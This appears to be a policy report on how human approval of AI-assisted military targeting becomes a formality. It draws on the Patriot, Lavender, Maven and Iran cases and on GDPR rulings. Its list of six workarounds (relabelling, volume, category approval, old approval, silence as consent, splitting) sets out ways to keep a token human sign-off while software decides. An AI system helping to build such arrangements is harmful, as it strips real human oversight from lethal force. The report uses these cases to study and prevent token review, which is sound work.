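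Outsiders cannot easily learn what the reviewers consider appropriate. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive. Published decisions could have given "appropriate" a firmer meaning over time, as court rulings do for vague words in statutes.

### Does the directive still stand?

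On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo, best known for its demand that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement of appropriate human judgment.

The public text of the memo, issued by the Pentagon under its newer name (Department of War, 2026), does not support the claim that it removed the human judgment requirement. It mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment, and Human Rights Watch quotes no passage that removes the requirement. The memo also has a classified annex, so the public text may not show the full policy. But US diplomats were still defending the standard in Geneva in March, and in June the president ordered an update of the directive, which would have made little sense if the memo had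 already done away with it.

The memo could still weaken the standard in practice. It lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and it creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so the board may be able to waive its senior reviews. The memo does not explain how this power relates to the deputy secretary's waiver. It also orders the department's chief digital and AI officer to make all existing AI guidance consistent with the new strategy, under which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

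The memo also says the department wants to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. But if a new model substantially changes the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon, the directive requires two more rounds of senior approval, which would be difficult to complete in a month.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", but the memorandum doesn't mention human judgment. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A commander who counts the mistaken strikes each evening and adjusts the software could satisfy that definition even if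 nobody looked at the targets beforehand.

It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so the 2023 text is the latest publicly known version. Shanahan, a veteran of Pentagon policy debates, told Breaking Defense that the deadline was tight but feasible if the changes were modest. Another interviewee saw more continuity than change in the president's memorandum. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to ask how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing such incidents.

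The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's responsible-AI strategy, but the department may lack the staff to apply its principles even if the wording remains in place. The office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

### The bills in Congress

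The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". If the bill becomes law, only Congress could change that requirement, whereas a defence secretary can rewrite a directive.

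The draft keeps the directive's word "appropriate" but would require the department to make sure that people use their judgment, not just that the weapon allows them to. If an officer approved 240 proposals without reading them, a critic could argue that the department had broken the law. The department could answer that a glance was appropriate in the circumstances, since the draft does not set a minimum either.

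The draft also requires systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Senator Mark Kelly added this provision, which *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. "Responsibility" is a weaker word than "judgment" for this purpose, because an officer can be responsible for a strike he never thought about.

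The draft's more specific provisions may do more. Operators must be able to supervise and stop a system and receive adequate monitoring data, and the system must record the data and logic behind its target selection. Those records would show why the software proposed a truck, but not whether the officer looked at the truck, unless the department also recorded the officer's review. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses and write the senior reviews into law. The Barrier Removal Board could not then waive the reviews, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements.

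The draft does not oppose autonomous weapons, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. It mostly follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted that bill into the base text. On 5 June the House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version, which tells the Pentagon to update its directive and take many of the same issues into account. Neither version was law in July, when the Arms Control Association described the Senate text's path through Congress as uncertain.

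### Meaningful human control

The organisation Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control" as a requirement for weapons in 2013. Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of campaign groups, told the UN group that states should require such control over the selection and engagement of targets "for each individual attack" and prohibit weapons that operate without it.

The campaigners' rule differs from the US standard mainly in where it requires human involvement. It applies to each use of a weapon and to two named functions, so a commander's general decision to deploy the Harpy would be hard to present as control over which radar it selects.

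However, "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate". The army in the invented case can truthfully say that an officer controls each attack, but people can still dispute whether his control is meaningful. The word is still of some use because it implies a minimum. Control that makes no difference to the outcome is not meaningful on any ordinary reading, whereas a commander in a hurry may sincerely consider very little judgment appropriate.

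The United States objects to "control" on legal grounds. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the UN group, its delegation said that IHL does not require "human control" as such, and that the aim of the law is to ensure weapons are used consistently with distinction, proportionality and precautions. On this view, human control is one way to reach a lawful result, and more of it is not always better, since a gunner who aims by hand may hit more civilians than a guided missile would. Supporters of human control can answer that IHL leaves the judgments behind an attack to people, as the ICRC insists, and that people cannot make those judgments about a target they have no control over.

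### The search for a compromise

The UN group's negotiators tried to combine the two approaches in a draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "control" was for states that wanted human control, while "context-appropriate", which is close to the Pentagon's "appropriate", was for states that wanted flexibility. Adding "control" improved the standard because it suggests that people can direct or stop the weapon as well as think about it. However, the draft left out "meaningful", which might have set a minimum. According to the Lieber Institute article, over 70 states in March 2026 supported a binding standard in one of these two forms, to apply throughout a weapon's life from design to use.

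At that session the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to Mako and Al-Thani, the delegation argued that these words better reflect the flexible standard in Pentagon policy. The directive does require weapon users to act with appropriate care.

"Good faith" changes the test from what the approver did to what the approver honestly believed. A commander who knowingly uses a sham review process would fail this test, but an officer who approves everything the software proposes because he trusts it completely would pass, since he believes he is doing his job. People with automation bias usually trust the software sincerely, so a good-faith standard would excuse most of it. The US wording also omits "control", and with it any suggestion that the person must be able to stop the weapon.

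The text the group adopted in September 2026 refers to "control and human judgement". The word "control" stayed in despite the US objection, which is the most important gain for the states that had fought for it. But "human" now appears only before "judgement", so the phrase, read literally, leaves open whether a person must exercise the control or software could do so on a commander's behalf. Human Rights Watch reads it more generously, as affirming that compliance with international law requires both human control and human judgment. States that share Türkiye's view that the words create no new standard can treat them as describing what they already do.

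The phrase lost much of its practical content when predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed. In the invented case, an officer who knew that the software was less reliable at night could check more carefully then. With an explanation of why it had classed a truck as a launcher, he could look for the error. If the software were predictable, a commander would know where it could be used safely, and traceable records would let an investigator reconstruct a bad strike.

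The US directive has a counterpart to each of the four. It requires weapons to function as anticipated in realistic conditions, its AI principles include "reliable" and "traceable", and it calls for technologies that the relevant personnel can explain. The cuts in Geneva therefore do not weaken US policy as it stood in 2023. But other states lost a shared commitment, and a company that sells to several armies has no common text to cite to all of them.

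Two other changes that Human Rights Watch lists also affect the human role. The text now covers only IHL rather than international law as a whole, so it leaves out human rights law, which governs most police work. It also drops "design and development", which weakens the demand that engineers build weapons people can understand. But if the human role applies only to the use of a weapon, an army will find it harder to argue that an engineer's decision years earlier was the human judgment the text requires.

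### Should the standard be flexible?

The ship's gun is the best argument for flexibility. An incoming missile may leave the crew a few seconds, so a rule that required a person to approve every shot would either disable the gun or create token approval, with a sailor ordered to press a button whenever it lights up. The sailor would add delay but no judgment, because the crew exercises its judgment earlier, when it decides where the gun may run on automatic.

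Mako and Al-Thani make a similar argument about a slower weapon. In their example, the operator of a loitering munition on a US destroyer in the Red Sea lets the software identify and track a suspected hostile vessel and the boats around it, then decides whether to attack. If the law required him to stay in manual mode throughout, he would respond more slowly to a fast threat, and this might not make anyone safer. US diplomats add that adversaries may not accept such limits.

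The case against flexibility is that pressure always lowers the level of judgment considered appropriate. The case of one operator assessing one ship is easy, but when software proposes thousands of targets, each cut in review time looks reasonable given the backlog, and a standard with no minimum gives nobody a reason to stop cutting. The Lieber Institute article, otherwise sympathetic to the US position, concedes that flexible judgment can "swiftly erode into nominal oversight" and cites reports that Israeli operators spent about twenty seconds on each target in Gaza.

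The word "appropriate" in the US phrase does not specify what to compare, and the Pentagon officials who apply it do not publish their reasons. Defenders of the phrase can reply that military lawyers apply other flexible words in the law of war every day, such as the proportionality rule's ban on "excessive" harm and the requirement that precautions be "feasible". But the proportionality rule does specify a comparison, between the expected harm to civilians and the expected military advantage.

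The ship's gun argument is sound, but it shows only that the requirement should vary with the weapon, not that there should be no minimum. A rule could let the gun fire by itself at objects over open sea and still require a person to examine the evidence before any strike on people in a town. Mako and Al-Thani end up close to this view. They recommend minimum review protocols, more explainable systems, and stricter control for high-risk functions. Without these, they expect the flexible standard to become "more formal than substantive".

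A flexible standard is also less useful to a company than to a government. The Pentagon applies "appropriate" to its own weapons and can ask its own officers what they did. A supplier that copies the word into a usage policy leaves its customer to decide what is appropriate, and would struggle to prove a breach even with the complete approval log.

### The Review Conference

States could have given the Geneva text legal force at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiations on a binding instrument. Jurist reports that opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, prevented this under the consensus rule. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections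 and argued that existing IHL already governs these weapons.

The conference instead gave the UN group a mandate to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and repeated its call for "meaningful human control". States will decide only after the instrument is drafted whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

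## How has human approval become a formality in military targeting?

The disputes in Washington and Geneva were about what people should do before a weapon fires, but evidence of what they have done comes from a few cases and varies in quality. Official inquiries examined the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003. Anonymous officers described Israel's Lavender system, and the Israeli army denies much of what they said. The public record is thinner for the 2026 US strikes on Iran and for the first reported killings by autonomous drones in Ukraine.

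### The Patriot in 2003

In automatic mode, the Patriot air-defence system fires unless an operator halts it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on 35 years of experience with the system, much of it as a US Army psychologist. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, so the Army at first told its units not to use automatic mode. It changed course after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to handle each step.

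During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence.

Commanders then tried to add a human check by having units put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a missile left. But the units kept the software in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false missile track, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. The director did not realise that the order amounted to a decision to fire, because in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The first available launcher fired, and its missile picked up the F-18 while searching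 for a ballistic missile that did not exist.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Such a design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriot units faced nine enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 friendly sorties. The friendly fire had causes besides misplaced trust. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", and batteries got little information from other radars. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied.

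An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews acted as the Army had trained them. The Army later accepted that the system can be wrong and taught crews to question its classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. About a decade after the incidents, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still found the training inadequate for complex engagements. Official policy had long required "positive human control" over such weapons without clearly defining it. In Hawley's experience, officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console met the requirement.

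### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, is based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described software that scores nearly every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns the traits of known members, such as their communication patterns, and looks for those traits in everyone else. At its peak it marked 37,000 people.

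The officers said that intelligence staff checked several hundred of the results by hand and found 90% of them correct. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. Before the war, according to testimony in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would approve it.

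The only remaining check was that the target was male, on the assumption that the armed groups had no women in their ranks. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that pace, one officer could clear all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. The officer in the invented case gets 240 proposals in a shift, which leaves two minutes for each.

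Spending longer on the male-only check would not have fixed it. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, an older brother or some other man. An officer who listened only for a male voice would hear one and approve the strike.

The reported error rate of about 10% comes from the early sample and concerns only whether the person belonged to Hamas. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower scores, and that when the army defined membership more broadly, the software began to mark police and civil defence workers. A 90% accuracy rate at one threshold doesn't apply to a lower one, so the true error rate at those times was probably higher.

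The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require them to assess the expected harm to civilians individually. The last claim contradicts officers who told Abraham that the army had fixed the permitted number of civilian deaths at 15 or 20 for each junior militant.

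The accounts may differ partly because what people did differed from what the directives require. But the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham describes. In it, the head of an Israeli military AI centre explained how a system finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his staff "rank the results and determine the threshold", and that people make the final decisions.

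*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them. Some of the claims are also better supported than others. Several officers described the male-only check, but in Abraham's article the 20-second figure is one officer's account of his own work. A +972 Magazine follow-up later attributed the figure to officers in general. It also stated that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. A contract that banned only fully autonomous weapons would therefore have allowed everything the officers described.

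### The strikes on Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Officials have confirmed that commanders used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from satellites, drones and intercepted communications on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days.

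Claude's part in this is less certain. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use Maven with Claude to list targets by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists after each round of strikes. The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates. But Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that Maven is more important to US targeting than Claude, which commentators had mistakenly treated as the main driver. That is consistent with CSIS's account, in which computer-vision models find and label objects in the imagery, while language models answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action.

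Very little is publicly known about human review. CSIS says analysts remain responsible for validating the labels and that Maven makes this "quick and straightforward". In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the aircraft or missiles available and orders the strike on the same screen. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target. Neither CSIS nor Klare gives the number of reviewers, the time they spent or the share of proposals they rejected. Without those figures, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the approvals were careful or token.

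On the first day of the campaign, a US cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that US intelligence maps still did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. He also reports that the school was on an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision, but says it is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime".

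Even if they are right, the case is relevant to human approval, because an officer who checked the proposal against the same outdated map would have confirmed it no matter how long he spent on the check.

### Drones without an approver

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that autonomous drones had killed two Russian soldiers in a battlefield test two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a New Scientist article, reports that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The claim is plausible, but it rests on Kokhanovskyy's word, and he has a commercial interest in drones. The test was a one-off. Kokhanovskyy wants to change Ukraine's rules, which currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

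The other case has physical evidence, though one side in the war collected it. On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone headed for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three civilians. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators studied the wreckage from this and several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. According to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), the investigators found a small Nvidia computer with unencrypted object-recognition software whose code was still readable.

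The drone did not choose the three people it killed, so that headline needs a qualification. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, explains that operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and that it flew without a link to them and failed to clear a building. He concludes that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". But if they picked that particular station, they came closer to choosing a specific target than Kokhanovskyy's team did when it sent drones to destroy whatever was in a field.

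In both cases people made a decision at launch, so a customer whose contract requires human approval could say the launch order was the approval. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also notes that if jamming cuts the link, nobody can verify what such a drone saw or targeted, even after the strike. A supplier who doubted the customer's account would then have no record to check.

### Would people do better alone?

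People also make terrible mistakes without machines. The Defense Science Board recorded a third friendly-fire incident from 2003, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery believed to be an enemy missile site. If the officials are right about Minab, people caused that disaster too. B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

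Software can also give people more time to think. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the first director of the project behind Maven, as saying that his colleagues used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The Israeli army claims that the Gospel, a related system that marks buildings, has reduced civilian casualties, though critics quoted in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) call it unproven at best.

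The Patriot missile system offers the best evidence for automation. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or loss of life. No crew could have done that by hand. But ballistic missiles are a narrow class of target that civilians never resemble, whereas a man with a mobile phone could be a civilian.

The published gains from decision-support systems are mostly in speed and staffing. In US exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. An army could use that gain to examine each target more carefully, or to strike more targets with fewer people. The officers say Israel chose to strike more targets, and RUSI likewise judges that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that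 four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Abraham's sources gave no error rate for the older manual process, so Lavender may not have been worse per target. But at a 10% error rate, a list of 50 commanders contains five mistakes and a list of 37,000 contains 3,700. Machine assistance can therefore increase total harm even if it reduces the harm from each strike.

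### Six workarounds

The cases suggest six ways in which a customer could have a human approval on record while a machine, in effect, decides.

1. Relabelling: the customer calls a weapon "decision support" or "semi-autonomous" because a person stands between the software's proposal and the strike, even if that person approves everything. The US directive leaves room for this, but none of the cases shows an army doing it to escape a rule.
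2. Volume: the software proposes more targets than the approver can examine, so each gets a glance. Israeli officers reported this and the IDF denies it, while in Iran the volume is documented but its effect on review is unknown.
3. Area or category approval: a person approves a place, a class of objects or a minimum score, and the machine picks the individual targets. Kokhanovskyy described the Bakhmut test in these terms, and Israeli officers described Lavender's threshold similarly.
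4. Old approval: the customer reuses an approval that someone gave on earlier facts or for an earlier version of the software. Officers reported this of Lavender, where one sample check justified later lists that the army drew up at lower thresholds.
5. Silence as consent: the machine acts unless somebody objects in time, and the customer counts the absence of an objection as approval. The Patriot's automatic mode works this way, and official inquiries documented the results.
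6. Splitting: several systems or suppliers each perform one step, so that none of them provides "the weapon". Maven's division of labour is documented, but its use to avoid a rule is only a possibility.

The approval of a single person as a target can also be out of date by the time of a strike. Israeli officers said they entered names into tracking software, including a version called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a marked person came home. B. said that the person then "immediately became a target". Sources said the army sometimes bombed a house when its target was not inside, because nobody had verified the information in real time. The approval of the name might have been sound when someone gave it, but it did not establish who was in the house when the army bombed it.

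Relabelling and splitting deserve attention, even though the evidence for them is weaker, because a customer could easily do either. The IDF describes Lavender as a database, perhaps sincerely, but a customer could use the same description to avoid a contract clause that restricted only "targeting systems". In Maven, a US intelligence agency produced computer-vision models, Palantir integrated the software, Anthropic supplied the language model, and other companies made the missiles. Each supplier could accurately say that its own product does not select and engage targets.

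### Evasion and drift

An army can end up with any of these six arrangements without meaning to evade anything. Hawley's history of the Patriot describes a mostly unplanned decline. Success in 1991 made the Army complacent, and it then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley had warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. The Army had ignored good advice, but it had no reason to fake human control of a weapon that might shoot down friendly aircraft.

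The Lavender accounts also describe human checks weakening over time. B. recalled that officers "did checks" at first but relied on the software once it seemed to be right most of the time. Superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. One source added about 1,200 new names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He told Abraham that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision.

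But some of the officers' allegations concern army policy. They said the army authorised general use of the lists, told them to treat the results almost as orders, and knew that the remaining supervision would not find the errors. If that is true, the army knowingly kept an ineffective approval step. This would not prove that it kept the step for appearances, since one officer openly defended the arrangement, arguing that a junior militant was not worth the time a full check would take.

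Better definitions can stop a customer from getting around a ban by relabeling a weapon. They do less to keep human review from becoming less thorough over time, because the customer may have described its process accurately when it signed the contract. Its officers may have read every file in the first week but only checked for a male voice by the third.

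## How do courts and regulators outside war tell real review from token review?

Lenders, insurers, employers and taxi apps also have people review a machine's output before acting on it, and courts and regulators have had to decide whether those people made any difference. None of the rules they apply governs military targeting, but their cases show which human approvals judges found inadequate, and why.

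The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. The rule has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

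A company can try to escape a rule that uses the word "solely" by having an employee sign each decision. The word "fully" in "fully autonomous weapons" creates the same problem.

### Authority, competence and data

In their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), the EU's data protection regulators, acting through the Article 29 Working Party, said that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". An employee who routinely applies a machine's profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result" does not count as human involvement.

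Under the guidelines, human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A senior manager who sees only a score lacks that data, and a junior clerk may lack the authority even with a complete file. The guidelines also tell companies to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage, which gives investigators a record to check.

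The guidelines do not specify whether "all the relevant data" must include anything the machine did not use. The Dutch data protection authority's later final guidance requires reviewers to weigh relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). This requirement matters because a reviewer who rechecks the same inputs will usually reach the same answer, as an officer with the outdated map of Minab would have done.

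### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

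The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has serious enough effects. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for the effects, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way.

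The judges worried that if only the bank's final act counted as the decision, SCHUFA could escape the rule by calling its scoring mere preparation. OQ could not then get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank generally would not have the information.

The ruling addresses the splitting workaround, because SCHUFA could not use the bank's final step as a defense. By the same reasoning, a company whose model ranks targets could not use an officer's final decision as a defense if the officer almost always follows the ranking.

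However, the court relied on the German finding about outcomes and did not examine how bank staff handled individual files. Close agreement with a machine can also mean the machine is usually right. In the invented case, 5% of the 240 proposals are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would still approve 228. How far the machine's output determines the result shows where to look for token approval but can't prove it.

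### Two signatures at Uber

The Amsterdam courts did examine the human reviewers. Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious behaviour, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. An internal protocol required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information.

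In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's review process as human intervention because two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account (WageIndicator's *March 2021* (2021)). The court relied largely on Uber's own description of the process. EU Law Analysis (2021) connects the outcome to Dutch civil procedure, in which a judge may treat one party's statement as established if the other side does not properly contest it. The drivers were poorly placed to contest Uber's statements about a risk team they had never met.

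The appeal court reached the opposite result for three of the four drivers in April 2023. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those three or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), the court found nothing to show that the Kraków team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the suspension permanent.

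The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible.

Uber lost on appeal even though it had two reviewers, a written protocol and a unanimity rule. Both courts considered the same arrangement, but only the appeal court expected Uber to show what the reviewers had done. Drafters of a usage policy also have to decide who carries the burden of proof. If the supplier has to prove that approvals were token, it will be in the same position as the drivers in 2021. A clause that requires the customer to show what its reviewers did puts the burden on the party that has the records.

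The interview gave Uber's staff information that the software had not supplied. An officer reviewing a target cannot interview the suspected fighter, but a second pass by a drone or a report from someone on the ground could also provide such information.

The appeal court ruled on Ola, another taxi app, on the same day. Ola's software could deduct money from drivers' earnings, and ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola* reports that the district court had classed those deductions as automated decisions in 2021. On appeal, the drivers sought information about Ola's "fraud probability score", earnings profiles and ride allocation. The court repeated that monitoring must not be "just a token act" and held that Ola had wrongly refused to provide this information (WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023)).

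In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) points out that the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. A person has no such right when an employee formally decides but an algorithm played a crucial supporting role, so a company can gain by adding a human. However, the court did not let Uber and Ola withhold everything as a trade secret. They had to disclose the factors their systems considered and the weights of those factors in aggregate. A supplier could ask an army for similar information about a targeting system.

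Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records €584,000 in penalty payments in October 2023, after Uber failed to comply with the rulings. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for other automatic deactivations of drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings. Uber has appealed. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, it denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

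The fine is of limited use for defining token review because the regulator found that no human had been involved at all. The regulator's deputy chair said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", a standard that a glance would satisfy. The rule may also change, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that the European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions.

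### The British test, and its weaker versions

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, so the influence of the machine's output matters. Ministers may also make regulations specifying whether particular arrangements count as meaningful human involvement.

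A government could use that power to specify what "meaningful" requires, but it could also use it to approve a weak procedure. The Act also relaxed the rules for decisions that fail the test. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about them and let them object and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

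In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, asks whether a person can really affect the outcome before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to change it. Including discretion is useful because an employee may be allowed in principle to reject a score, while a manager's instructions never let him do so.

According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the regulator published a draft of its updated guidance in March, and the guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the finished code into account, whereas ordinary guidance doesn't bind them. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful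 human involvement inconsistently.

The same Act has weaker rules for bodies that do security work. The police must normally tell people about solely automated decisions and let them contest these decisions. They can skip those steps for reasons such as protecting national security, if they reconsider the decision as soon as practicable with meaningful human involvement. Later reconsideration can restore a wrongly cancelled licence but can't reverse a death from a missile strike.

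A decision by the intelligence services counts as "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer with an approve button and a reject button has that opportunity even if he reads nothing. The word "allow" in the US directive on autonomous weapons creates the same weakness. Parliament included the word "meaningful" in the rules for banks and the police but not in those for the intelligence services, whose work is closest to targeting.

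### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies at an earlier stage. Companies that build high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of what the Act calls "automation bias". Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

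The Dutch regulator has already drawn on Article 14 in the consultation draft of its guidance on the older rule (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025)). But Article 14 is mostly about what a system makes possible, and a well-designed screen can warn an officer about automation bias every day without changing how many proposals he rejects.

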